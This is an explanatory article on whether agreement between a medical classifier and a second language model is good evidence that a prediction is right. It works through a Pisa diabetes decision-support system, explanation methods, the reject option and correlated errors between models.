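# Using agreement between a classifier and an independent explanation to decide when to trust a medical prediction

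## What does it mean to trust a prediction only when an explanation agrees?

Clinical decision support systems are programs that give doctors and nurses a prediction about a patient, such as a likely diagnosis. Many contain a classifier, a model trained on past records to assign a patient one label from a fixed set. The most accurate classifiers are often the hardest to interpret, so some developers add a second model that produces both a label and an explanation for it. This model uses the same patient data and set of labels, but has no access to the classifier's output. Some systems show the explanation only when the two labels match. Others accept the label without human review when the two match, and pass the case to a person when they differ. Researchers have tested few such systems directly, so most of the evidence comes from related research on model agreement, systems that can abstain,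 and clinicians who work with AI advice.

*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a diabetes system that always shows the doctor a classifier's prediction, but shows a second model's explanation only when that model makes the same prediction. Suppose a 50-year-old woman has a raised blood glucose reading and a high body mass index, and the classifier outputs "diabetes". If the second model also outputs "diabetes", her doctor sees the label with a paragraph of reasons under it: her glucose is above the normal range, and her weight and age add to the risk. If the second model outputs "no diabetes", with the explanation that one reading taken after a meal is weak evidence, the doctor sees only "diabetes", because the classifier's prediction has priority.

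If the doctor knows the software's rule and only two labels exist, she can infer from the missing paragraph that the second model output "no diabetes", and she lacks only the argument for it. If nobody has told her the rule, she may think the gap is a fault in the display.

### Explaining the classifier

The most common explanations of a classifier give each input a number for how much it counted for or against the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such method, LIME, using the example of a patient for whom a classifier predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight, and a doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

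To find the weights, the software makes many copies of the case with some features removed and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the classifier, L measures how badly g reproduces f near the patient, π defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity. The weights describe the classifier's behaviour only near this patient, so they may be wrong for another.

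Such a list can expose a bad classifier that has high accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. It relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguish trust in a model, which a hospital needs before installing it, from trust in a single prediction, which a doctor needs before acting on it. A rule that compares labels patient by patient concerns trust in single predictions.

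SHAP, the other widely used method, divides credit using a rule from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use an invented sickness score that equals 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if she has both, and 0 if she has neither. To divide a score of 2 between the symptoms, SHAP adds them one at a time. If fever is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 5, and cough then lowers it to 2, so fever gets +5 and cough gets −3. If cough is added first, the numbers swap. SHAP averages over the two orders, so each symptom gets +1.

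That answer depends on what it means to leave a symptom out. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of sharing the credit meets their conditions, but as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof doesn't specify how to score a case with features missing. In the example, a missing symptom counts as absent. If it instead counts as unknown, in a population where half the people have a fever and, independently, half have a cough, the starting score is the population average, 3, and each symptom gets −0.5. Each symptom's contribution has changed from positive to negative, although the patient and the patient's score are the same.

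### A second model's reasons for its own label

Large language models can write explanations in sentences, which many clinicians will find easier to read than a list of weights. Developers use these models in two different ways, and the explanations can look identical.

In *DiagnoLLM* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a classifier detects Alzheimer's disease from gene activity with 88.0% accuracy. A language model then turns the classifier's output, along with a score for how much each input mattered, into a report for a doctor or a patient. Because the report starts from the classifier's label, it will nearly always support that label, so its support should not count as a second opinion.

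In the other arrangement, the language model receives only the patient's data and must choose its own label. The reasons it gives support that label, but they don't explain the classifier's prediction even when the two labels match, because the classifier may have reached "diabetes" in a different way. However, only this arrangement allows the language model to disagree with the classifier, which must be possible for a rule based on agreement to work.

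An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced a prediction, rather than merely sounding right. The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) treats faithfulness as a requirement in medicine. A language model's written explanation can be unfaithful even when it explains the model's own label. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) gives the example of an urgent-care clinic where software helps decide which patients with chest pain need a cardiologist the same day. A staff member asks the language model what would happen if only troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, went from elevated to normal. The reply is that it depends on the overall picture. With a linear model, the question has a definite answer because each input has a fixed weight, and anyone can check that answer by changing the input.

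One common remedy for invented content is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents and supplies them to the language model as source material. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, proposed it because a language model's stored knowledge is hard to update and comes without sources. Their models wrote more specific and more factual text than a comparable model without retrieval. For the woman with high glucose, the software might fetch a reference article on diabetes screening, and the doctor could then check the paragraph against it. The model can still misapply a correct passage to the patient.

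### Three rules that are easy to confuse

An explanation gate always shows the clinician the classifier's label, but shows the second model's reasons only when that model's label matches the classifier's. The clinician makes every decision, with or without the reasons.

A decision gate automatically accepts a label when two models agree on it and sends every other case to a person. No clinician looks at the patient's data before an accepted label takes effect, and the models need not give written reasons. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied such a rule on 300 patient messages to an online consultation site, each of which needed one of four labels, from self-care to emergency referral. Labels that two models agreed on were reliable for self-care but not for urgent review by a clinician. Zhou and Li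 therefore warn against treating agreement as sufficient reason to accept any label, and they advise against running such a system without human oversight. The study measured model agreement on past messages, and no clinicians used the output.

The remaining rule, which exists only in research, filters predictions by ground truth, the reference label against which researchers score them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) used this rule in an experiment with 259 clinicians, who decided on paper how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model scored each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and several physicians had already established the true diagnoses from the charts. In one arm, the software withheld every wrong prediction. It also withheld a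 few correct ones, about 11% of all those withheld, to imitate an imperfect mechanism. When it withheld a prediction, the clinician read "the model defers to you" and decided without it.

That message is an example of deferral, in which the system tells the clinician that it gives no output on a case and leaves the decision to her. The design let Jabbour and colleagues study how people react to withheld advice without building a good detector of wrong advice. No hospital could run the same filter on live patients, because the filter depends on knowing the correct diagnosis, and a hospital that already knew it would not need the prediction. Unlike an explanation gate, which leaves every wrong label in place, the filter removed wrong labels from the screen.

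### The same rules applied to 100 patients

In a hypothetical example, both models label each of 100 patients as having diabetes or not.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 70 | 12 |
| Classifier wrong | 8 | 10 |

With only two possible labels, the models match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 80 of the 100 patients. Coverage is the share of cases that pass the gate, here 80%. The agreed error rate is the share of passing cases in which the shared label is wrong, here 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. The classifier alone is wrong on 18 of the 100 patients, so a match is somewhat informative. It would be more informative if the models erred independently, because both would then be wrong on only about 4 patients (0.18 × 0.22 ≈ 4%). The excess over 4 reflects error correlation, the tendency of two models to be wrong on the same cases.

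Under an explanation gate, the doctor sees all 100 labels, 18 of them wrong, and reads 80 explanations, 10 of which support a wrong label. Under a decision gate, she reviews only 20 patients, but 10 others get a wrong label that nobody has reviewed. A perfect filter based on the ground truth would show her only the classifier's 82 correct labels. Comparing two labels cannot do this, because they match both in the 70 cases where they are right and in the 10 where they are wrong.

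### The reject option

Selective prediction is the broader idea of letting a system withhold its output on cases where it is likely to be wrong. A decision gate is one form of it, while an explanation gate is less closely related because it withholds only the explanation.

The idea is much older than language models. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) designed a machine to read worn or badly printed characters. It had one channel for each character and another for rejection, and one of his aims was to minimize errors at a given rejection rate. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he worked out the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

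*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave the definitions that much later work uses. It describes a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier f paired with a selection function g, which in the simplest case equals 1 for a case the system accepts and 0 for a case it rejects. Coverage is the average of g over all cases. Risk is the average loss on accepted cases, calculated as the average of (loss × g) divided by coverage. If g is 1 whenever the two labels match and each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the risk in the example is 0.10 / 0.80, the same 12.5%. In this framework, a developer can set a maximum error, such as 2%, and look for the largest coverage that allows it. Simply requiring two labels to match gives one coverage and one error rate, which the developer can adjust only by changing a model.

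El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied a method that considers every candidate classifier that fits the training data perfectly, and answers only when all of them give the same label. The method never makes a mistake if the labels contain no noise and the true rule is among the candidates, because a unanimous answer must then be the true one. But it leaves some cases unanswered, and for some families of candidates it can reject every case. Neither condition for this guarantee holds in a clinic, because medical records contain wrong diagnoses, and when a classifier and a language model agree, there is no reason to think either is the true rule.

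Modern systems decline to make a prediction for two main reasons, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity and novelty. In an ambiguous case, the available data do not determine the label, as when patients with the same measurements have different outcomes. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. An ambiguous patient might need another test, while a novel one might need a specialist, but the doctor cannot tell which kind of patient she has from a mismatch between two labels alone. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the example of a model that cannot determine whether a tumour is benign and flags the scan for a radiologist.

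### Why anyone would hide an explanation

The main reason to require agreement is to keep invented or misleading explanations away from clinicians, which Mannocci and colleagues give as the purpose of their rule. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) gives this worry some basis. In that study, a senior endocrinologist judged patients' risk from their clinical notes and then read a language model's explanations of the same notes. Some explanations closely followed the specialist's reasoning, but others sounded plausible while relying on weak or irrelevant signals. None changed the specialist's mind, which is somewhat reassuring, but this was one expert with a handful of cases and a reason to read carefully. A tired junior doctor may be easier to persuade. A fluent explanation could plausibly strengthen automation bias, the habit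 of following a machine's advice when it is wrong.

The other motive is to save time, since Hendrickx and colleagues list as a benefit of rejection that people need to step in on only a small number of cases. Only the decision gate provides this benefit. In the example, an explanation gate saves the doctor from reading 20 paragraphs, but she still has to assess all 100 patients.

An explanation gate can also hide useful objections from the doctor. When there are only two labels, every paragraph it hides supports the label the classifier did not choose. Of the 20 paragraphs hidden in the example, twelve support the wrong label, and the doctor is probably better off without them. The other eight support the right label and might lead her to question the classifier's mistakes, which stay on her screen. Hiding all 20 makes sense if the classifier is usually right when the two models disagree,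 and if doctors cannot tell the good objections from the bad ones by reading them.

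## How does one such system work, step by step?

The case for hiding a second model's conflicting output depends on how often the classifier is right when the two models disagree. Mannocci and colleagues published enough figures about their diabetes system, developed at the University of Pisa, to calculate this rate for one dataset. The system consists of a classifier, a standard explanation method, a language model that can look up medical articles, and a selector, which is a short rule that controls what the doctor sees on screen. As far as they know, it is the first clinical decision support system to combine a standard classifier and explanation method with a language model that retrieves documents.

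### The classifier and its LIME explanation

The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label. Each tree compares a patient's measurements, such as glucose, with a series of cut-offs.

Mannocci and colleagues trained the forest on the Pima Indians Diabetes Database, a public dataset that machine-learning researchers often use. It covers 768 women aged 21 or over, of whom 268 have diabetes, according to *An Effective Model-Based Voting Classifier for Diabetes Mellitus Classification*. Each record has eight measurements: glucose, insulin, blood pressure, body mass index, skin thickness, age, number of pregnancies and a score for family history.

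They used 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing. Only 35% of the women have diabetes, so a forest trained on the raw records might predict "no diabetes" too often. To counter this, they repeated randomly chosen diabetic records in the training data until the two groups were the same size.

LIME then explains each of the forest's labels. One test patient is 36 years old, with a glucose reading of 187 and a body mass index of 36.4, and the forest correctly labels her as having diabetes. LIME gives a weight of +0.319 to her glucose being above 139, +0.114 to her body mass index being above 36.38 and +0.067 to her age being between 29 and 40. Her skin thickness counts slightly against diabetes, at −0.041, and the other four measurements hardly matter.

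A doctor might well question the cut-off of 36.38, since no guideline uses it and the patient exceeds it by only 0.02. Mannocci and colleagues worry that cut-offs with no basis in medical practice will confuse clinicians and make them trust the system less, which is one reason they added a language model.

### The language model and its library

The language model runs inside MedRAG, a toolkit for answering medical questions that Xiong, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024). MedRAG cuts a collection of reference texts into short snippets. For each question, a search program called a retriever picks the most relevant snippets, 32 by default, and MedRAG adds them to the prompt.

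The Pisa system's library is StatPearls, a set of clinical reference articles that Xiong and colleagues divided into about 301,000 snippets. Its retriever is MedCPT, which was trained on search records from PubMed, the database of biomedical abstracts. Its language model is Mixtral, which a hospital can run on its own computers. Xiong and colleagues suggest Mixtral for settings where patient privacy is a key concern, and Mannocci and colleagues warn that sending clinical data to a closed commercial model could breach confidentiality.

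This library probably does not make Mixtral's labels more accurate. When Xiong and colleagues tested retrieval on 7,663 multiple-choice questions, Mixtral's average score rose from 61.4% to 69.5%. But they combined four collections and four retrievers, and nearly all of the gain came from questions about published research. On questions from US medical licensing exams, Mixtral's score fell from 64.1% to 60.0%.

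They also tested the Pisa system's pairing of StatPearls and MedCPT with GPT-3.5, which scored lower with retrieval than without it on all five question sets, although the differences on the three exam sets were small. They generally advise against relying on any single collection other than PubMed. *MRAG* (2026), a newer benchmark in English and Chinese, found that retrieval improves results overall, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the collection, search method and prompt.

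No model in these tests had to diagnose diabetes from eight measurements. Mannocci and colleagues do not report results for Mixtral without the library, so their results don't show how much the library contributed to Mixtral's labels.

### Three tasks, three prompts

Mannocci and colleagues call the language model and its library the enhancer module. They use it for three tasks, with different information in the prompt for each.

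| Task | What the prompt contains | What the module returns |
|---|---|---|
| Context explanation | Patient's measurements, forest's label, LIME's main features | LIME's explanation rewritten in plain language |
| Classifier and XAI | Patient's measurements only | Its own label, with reasons |
| Question and answer | Patient's measurements, forest's label, LIME's main features, doctor's question | An answer in plain language |

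For the context explanation, Mixtral turns LIME's list of weights into prose for a medical professional with no technical background. The prompt includes instructions to draw on medical knowledge and to mention caveats where appropriate. It also includes the forest's label, so the explanation is not a second opinion.

In the "classifier and XAI" (explainable AI) task, the module acts as the second model. It was not given the training records, so its label comes from Mixtral's general knowledge and the retrieved snippets. The module is prompted for step-by-step reasoning, a label of 1 or 0, a ranking of the measurements by importance and the rule applied to each one. It is also prompted for "a definite and clear answer", so it has no way to report that a case is borderline. A patient just over some threshold gets the same kind of output as one with an extreme reading.

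The ranking in that output may not reflect how the language model used the measurements. Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, checked this on the same dataset with other language models, but not Mixtral. They asked each model to rank the eight measurements, then tested how much it relied on each one by removing that measurement and recording the drop in performance. The stated and measured rankings were nearly identical for DeepSeek-Llama-8B, with a correlation of 0.95, but almost unrelated for GPT-4.1-mini, with a correlation of −0.10.

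The question-and-answer task lets the doctor type a question after seeing the results. Mannocci and colleagues describe it as using all of the system's information, but their prompt leaves out the label and reasons that the module produced as a classifier. Suppose the two labels differ and the doctor asks why no explanation has appeared. Mixtral receives the forest's label and the features LIME found most influential, but not the different label it gave the same patient earlier. Its answer therefore cannot include the disagreement, and may well defend the forest's label.

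### The selector

The selector receives the forest's label, the rewritten LIME explanation, and the module's label and reasons. In the version that Mannocci and colleagues tested, the selector acts as an explanation gate and passes the module's reasons only if the two labels match.

For the 36-year-old patient, both labels are "diabetes", so the selector passes the module's explanation. The explanation cites four retrieved documents and bases the diagnosis on her glucose reading of 187, which is above the range for prediabetes. The explanation has flaws, but the selector would pass any text that came with a matching label.

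The rule applies only to the module's reasons for its own label. Mannocci and colleagues do not specify whether the rewritten LIME explanation stays on the screen when the labels differ. If it does, the doctor still reads a fluent paragraph supporting the forest's label and may never notice that anything is missing.

The paper presents the rule as a minimal example and suggests that later versions could also account for each model's confidence and the risk of a mistake.

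### Results on the test patients

| | Random forest | MedRAG module |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Recall for diabetes | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Precision for diabetes | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| F1 score for diabetes | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Recall for no diabetes | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Recall for diabetes is the share of diabetic patients that a model finds, precision is the share of its "diabetes" labels that are correct, and the F1 score combines the two. Mannocci and colleagues give most weight to the F1 score and to recall for diabetes, because accuracy can make a poor model look good on this dataset. A program that output "no diabetes" for every woman would be right about 65% of the time. The two models do almost equally well on women without diabetes, but the module performs worse overall because it misses more women with diabetes.

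The two labels matched for 82% of the patients. Mannocci and colleagues report that the most common outcome was both models being right, followed by both being wrong. When the models disagreed, they found that the forest was right more often than the module.

Newer language models do better on this dataset. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a library, reached an accuracy of 0.758 with no worked examples and 0.820 with some labelled patients in the prompt. The comparison is rough because they used different test records, but a stronger language model could probably match the forest. There would then be little reason to give the forest's label priority.

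### Four groups of patients

The two accuracies and the agreement rate are enough to calculate the size of all four groups. The results below come from rounded figures, so each could be off by about a percentage point.

Call the forest's accuracy a₁, the module's accuracy a₂ and the agreement rate A. The sum a₁ + a₂ + A counts every patient on whom both models are right three times, and every other patient once. Subtracting 1 removes one count for everybody and leaves twice the share on whom both are right:

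Both right = (a₁ + a₂ + A − 1) / 2 = (0.75 + 0.71 + 0.82 − 1) / 2 = 0.64

Both wrong = (1 + A − a₁ − a₂) / 2 = (1 + 0.82 − 0.75 − 0.71) / 2 = 0.18

Only the forest is then right for 0.75 − 0.64 = 0.11 of the patients, and only the module for 0.71 − 0.64 = 0.07. A test set of 154 patients (a fifth of the 768 records), including 54 diabetic women, fits the published accuracies, recalls and agreement rate. The table gives the implied number of patients in brackets.

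| | Module right | Module wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forest right | 0.64 (99) | 0.11 (17) |
| Forest wrong | 0.07 (11) | 0.18 (27) |

When the labels match, they are correct about 78% of the time (0.64 / 0.82). The forest is right on 75% of all patients, so its accuracy is only 3 percentage points higher when the module agrees. That gain is uncertain because the 78% is based on about 126 matching cases and has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way.

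The gate also lets most of the forest's mistakes through. The forest is wrong on 25% of patients, and the module makes the same mistake on 18% of all patients. About 72% of the forest's errors therefore reach the doctor with a supporting explanation, compared with about 85% of its correct labels. If the two models' mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only about 7% of patients.

### Diabetic patients whom both models miss

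The most harmful of these shared errors is probably a wrong "no diabetes" prediction, because it could delay treatment. The published figures don't include the exact number of such wrong predictions, but they do put limits on it.

The forest misses 17 of the 54 diabetic women, so there can be at most 17 whom both models miss. Both models are wrong on 27 patients, including some healthy women. The module wrongly labels 20 of the 100 healthy women diabetic, so at most 20 of the 27 can be healthy, and at least 7 must be diabetic women whom both models miss.

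Between 7 and 17 of the 54 diabetic women, or 13% to 31%, therefore get a wrong "no" from both models. Their doctors would see "no diabetes" on the screen, followed by a paragraph of medical reasons. Without the module, they would see the same wrong label, but with less to persuade them it was right.

By the same arithmetic, both models wrongly label between 10 and 20 of the healthy women as diabetic. Those errors are easier to catch, because a doctor would normally order another blood test before starting treatment.

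### What Mannocci and colleagues conclude

Mannocci and colleagues conclude that the forest should remain the system's main classifier. They also take the models' strong agreement as a sign that the module's explanations can complement standard ones, making the system easier to interpret and trust.

At an agreement rate of 82%, most patients would get an explanation. The rate is not evidence that the explanations are good or that doctors would trust the system more, and no clinicians took part in the experiment.

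The researchers call their results preliminary and say the main limitation is the small dataset, which they attribute to the amount of computation that retrieval requires. They plan to try other clinical datasets and classifiers, and a language model built for medicine.

The results also depend on the dataset. *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians* criticises studies of the Pima data for overlooking how common diabetes is in that population and what can go wrong when an algorithm trained on one population is applied to another. In the Pisa test, 64% of the forest's "diabetes" labels were correct. Suppose a clinic used the same forest on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had diabetes, and its recall stayed the same for patients with and without diabetes. It would correctly label 69 patients as diabetic and wrongly label another 189 as diabetic, so only 27% of its "diabetes"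 labels would be correct.

### When the labels differ

The two models disagree on 28 of the 154 patients. The forest is right on 17 of these (about 61%) and the module on the other 11. This is some reason to prefer the forest's label when they disagree, but a split this uneven could easily arise by chance.

The forest labels 58 patients as diabetic and the module labels 50. Since the totals differ by eight, 18 of the 28 disagreements must be cases where the screen shows "diabetes" and the hidden explanation argues against it. In the other 10, the screen shows "no diabetes" while the hidden explanation argues for diabetes. Any of those 10 women could have diabetes, and for those who do, the hidden explanation might have prompted a further test.

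Mannocci and colleagues want the selector to hold back information when the system's confidence is low or its parts conflict. But when the labels conflict, the system still shows the forest's label as usual, even though it is wrong for about 39% of these patients, compared with 22% when the labels match. A doctor who doesn't know the rule has no reason to trust the label less.

Mannocci and colleagues do not propose wording for the screen in these cases. "A second model gave a different label" would make clear to the doctor what had happened, whereas "No explanation available" would still sound like a technical fault. The message could also include the forest's record, for example that it was right in about six out of ten such cases in testing. However, a hospital would need far more than 28 cases to rely on that figure.

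The system could also withhold the forest's label and defer to the doctor. In this test, doing so would have withheld 11 wrong labels, but also 17 correct ones.

Mannocci's later project, *TRIAGE*, adds this option. Its selector assesses the quality of the evidence and any conflicts between the sources, then either picks the most reliable prediction and explanation or abstains. The forest's label no longer has automatic priority. The project covers five public datasets, including the Pima data. Conventional classifiers and their explanations were the most reliable source in most cases, and the selector chose the language model's output for only a limited subset of patients.

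## How much does agreement between two models prove?

When two models agree, how much a doctor should trust their answer depends on how often each model is wrong and how often both are wrong about the same patients.

### If the models erred independently

Suppose the classifier is right with probability a₁ and the second model with probability a₂, and an error by one makes an error by the other no more or less likely. With two possible labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

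Agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ make independent errors on a yes-or-no label, they agree in a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) of cases. The share of agreed labels that are correct is a₁a₂ divided by that total. In the diabetes test by Mannocci and colleagues, the accuracies were 0.75 and 0.71, so independent errors would give 60.5% agreement, and 88% of the agreed labels would be correct. The actual models agreed on 82% of patients, but only 78% of the agreed labels were correct.

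Agreement became more common but weaker evidence of a correct prediction, because the matches beyond those expected from independent models included as many shared errors as shared correct answers. This equal split occurs whenever the two models' accuracies stay fixed. Here each group grew by about 11 percentage points, with shared correct answers rising from 53% to 64% of patients and shared errors from 7% to 18%. An unexpectedly high agreement rate between two mediocre models is therefore a warning sign that they make the same mistakes.

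Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate of joint error into two terms. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the error correlation, then

Both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint error rate that independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess. In the diabetes test the first term is 0.25 × 0.29 ≈ 0.07, the excess is about 0.11 and the square root is about 0.20, so ρ is about 0.55, compared with 0 for independent errors. Joint error cannot exceed the error rate of the more accurate model, here 25%, so the observed 18% is closer to that maximum than to the 7% expected if errors were independent.

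### What an agreement rate leaves out

An agreement rate means little without the accuracy of both models. For a yes-or-no prediction, two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree in 82% of cases (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). When they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time. Two models that are each 50% accurate could also agree in 82% of cases if they shared most of their mistakes, but they would be right in only half of those cases.

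Researchers often correct the agreement rate for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected if each model assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. The forest labels about 38% of patients diabetic and the language model about 32%, so C is 54% and kappa is about 0.61. Error correlation uses a different baseline, the 60.5% above, which assumes that the models have their actual accuracy but make unrelated mistakes.

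The difference matters because two good models get a high kappa by both being right most of the time. The table compares the diabetes test with two independent models that each correctly label 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, in a population where 35% have the disease.

| | Diabetes test | Two independent models, each 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.62 |
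| Error correlation | 0.55 | 0 |
| Accuracy when labels match | 78% | 98.8% |

Kappa barely separates a pair whose agreement is nearly conclusive from a pair whose agreement adds three points to the classifier's accuracy.

### When the disease is rare

Even a figure of 98.8% can be misleading. Suppose the same two models screen 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have a disease, and the models' errors are independent of each other among the sick and among the healthy.

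| | 100 sick patients | 9,900 healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Both models "yes" | 81 | 99 |
| Models differ | 18 | 1,782 |
| Both models "no" | 1 | 8,019 |

An agreed "yes" is right for 81 of 180 patients, or 45%, while an agreed "no" is wrong for one of 8,020. Accuracy over all the agreed cases is 98.8% because nearly all of them are healthy people with an agreed "no". The second model helps a great deal, since a "yes" from one model alone would be right only about 8% of the time. But a decision gate that treated both kinds of agreement alike would still accept 99 false alarms along with the 81 true cases.

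If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5 in both groups, both models would wrongly label about 545 healthy patients "yes", and a "yes" from both would be right only 14% of the time.

Kappa is hard to interpret here too, because it falls from 0.62 to 0.07 when prevalence drops from 35% to 1%, even though the models are the same and their errors are still independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoids kappa because it mixes up prevalence with dependence, and measures the correlation between errors directly.

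### Why errors fall on the same cases

Software engineers worked on this problem forty years ago. To make critical systems safer, they proposed having separate teams write several versions of a program, running all of them on each input and taking the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams are not enough. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that such teams might write that fail on input x. A randomly chosen program then fails with probability p, the average of θ. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging that over all inputs gives

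Both fail = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs will fail together more often than they would by chance, even if the teams never communicate.

Two models can be wrong on the same patients more often than chance would predict, because some patients are hard for both. Suppose each model is wrong on 2% of easy patients, who make up 80% of the total, and on 42% of hard ones. Each is then wrong on 10% of patients overall. If their errors were independent across all patients, both would be wrong on 1% of them. If their errors are independent only within each group, both are wrong on 3.6%.

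Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the others all succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. Yet several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts, and some inputs caused eight of the 27 to fail. When asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers. Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson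 Experiment*.

A patient may be hard to classify because the record lacks the deciding fact. Both models in the diabetes test use the same eight measurements, so both could easily misclassify a diabetic woman whose glucose happened to be normal that day. Two language models may also have learned the same outdated advice from the same web pages.

Wrong reference labels make two models appear to share more errors than they do. If 2% of the labels are wrong, two independent models that are each 90% accurate will appear to be wrong together on 2.6% of patients instead of 1%, mostly because researchers count their shared correct answers as mistakes. Label errors probably explain only a little of the dependence that studies find. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, deliberately corrupted up to 10% of their labels, the average error correlation in a group of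 language models rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

### A condition under which agreement proves a lot

In co-training, two models learn from different parts of each example, such as the words on a web page and the words in links pointing to it, and each model's predictions on unlabelled examples help train the other. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved a bound on the error of such models that justifies training them to agree. The bound assumes that the two parts are independent of each other once the true label is fixed, which is a strong condition.

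In a simplified case, two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ make errors independently, so they disagree at a rate of p₁ + p₂(1 − 2p₁). If both error rates are below one half, the disagreement rate is at least as large as either of them. It would then be an upper bound on each model's error rate that anyone can measure without knowing the correct diagnoses.

The diabetes models disagreed on 18% of patients. A hospital that assumed independence would conclude that the forest was wrong on at most 18% of patients, but it was wrong on 25%. The hospital could not have discovered this mistake from the unlabelled data.

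### Different language models that agree

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. This figure matters when there are more than two labels, because two wrong models can then disagree, which shows that at least one of them is wrong.

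Those models are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes, but Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The newest evidence fits that trend. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. By the formula above, two such models with 92% accuracy would be right on about 95% of the cases where they agreed, compared with 99% for independent models.

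Adding more models helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models gave the same label for 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent models, each as accurate as these, would have been right on 99.99% of the items they agreed on. A standard formula treats n correlated models as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between the models. This gives 2.2 votes for Kohli's nine models and 1.3 for the two in the diabetes test.

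How hard people find an item explains little of these shared errors. Kohli grouped items by how much the 100 annotators disagreed, and this explained only 7% of the gap between the nine models' majority vote and that of independent models, or 13.5% with finer groups. Eckhardt and Lee's result still holds, because θ measures what is hard for the models, which may look easy to a person. If clinical models behave the same way, a doctor can't count on recognising the patients for whom a match is unsafe.

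Different models can make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

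Medical results are fewer and more mixed. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 169 radiology questions to 34 language models. The stronger the consensus on a question, the more models answered it correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.88. That correlation somewhat overstates how reliable consensus is, because whenever the majority is right, the size of the majority equals the share of models that are right. The models strongly agreed on a wrong answer for only about 1% of questions, which is better evidence that consensus is reliable. However, agreement among 34 models is a much stricter test than agreement between two.

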